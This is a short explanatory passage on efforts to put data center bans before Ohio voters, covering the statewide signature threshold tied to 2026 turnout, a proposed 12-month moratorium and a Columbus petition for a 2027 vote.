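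Getting a statewide data center ban on the ballot may be harder in 2027 than it was in 2026. Ohio requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and turnout in November 2026 was a record (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*). Voters who turned out to reject data centers may therefore have raised the number of signatures needed to propose a ban. If 5 million people voted for governor, for example, the organizers would need 500,000 signatures.

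Conserve Ohio has also asked legislators to pass a 12-month statewide moratorium before the end of 2026. In Columbus, supporters of a charter ban have the city's approval to collect signatures for a possible vote in 2027. They need just over 12,000, according to *Columbus could see ballot issue banning large data centers in 2027* (Shillcock, 2026).
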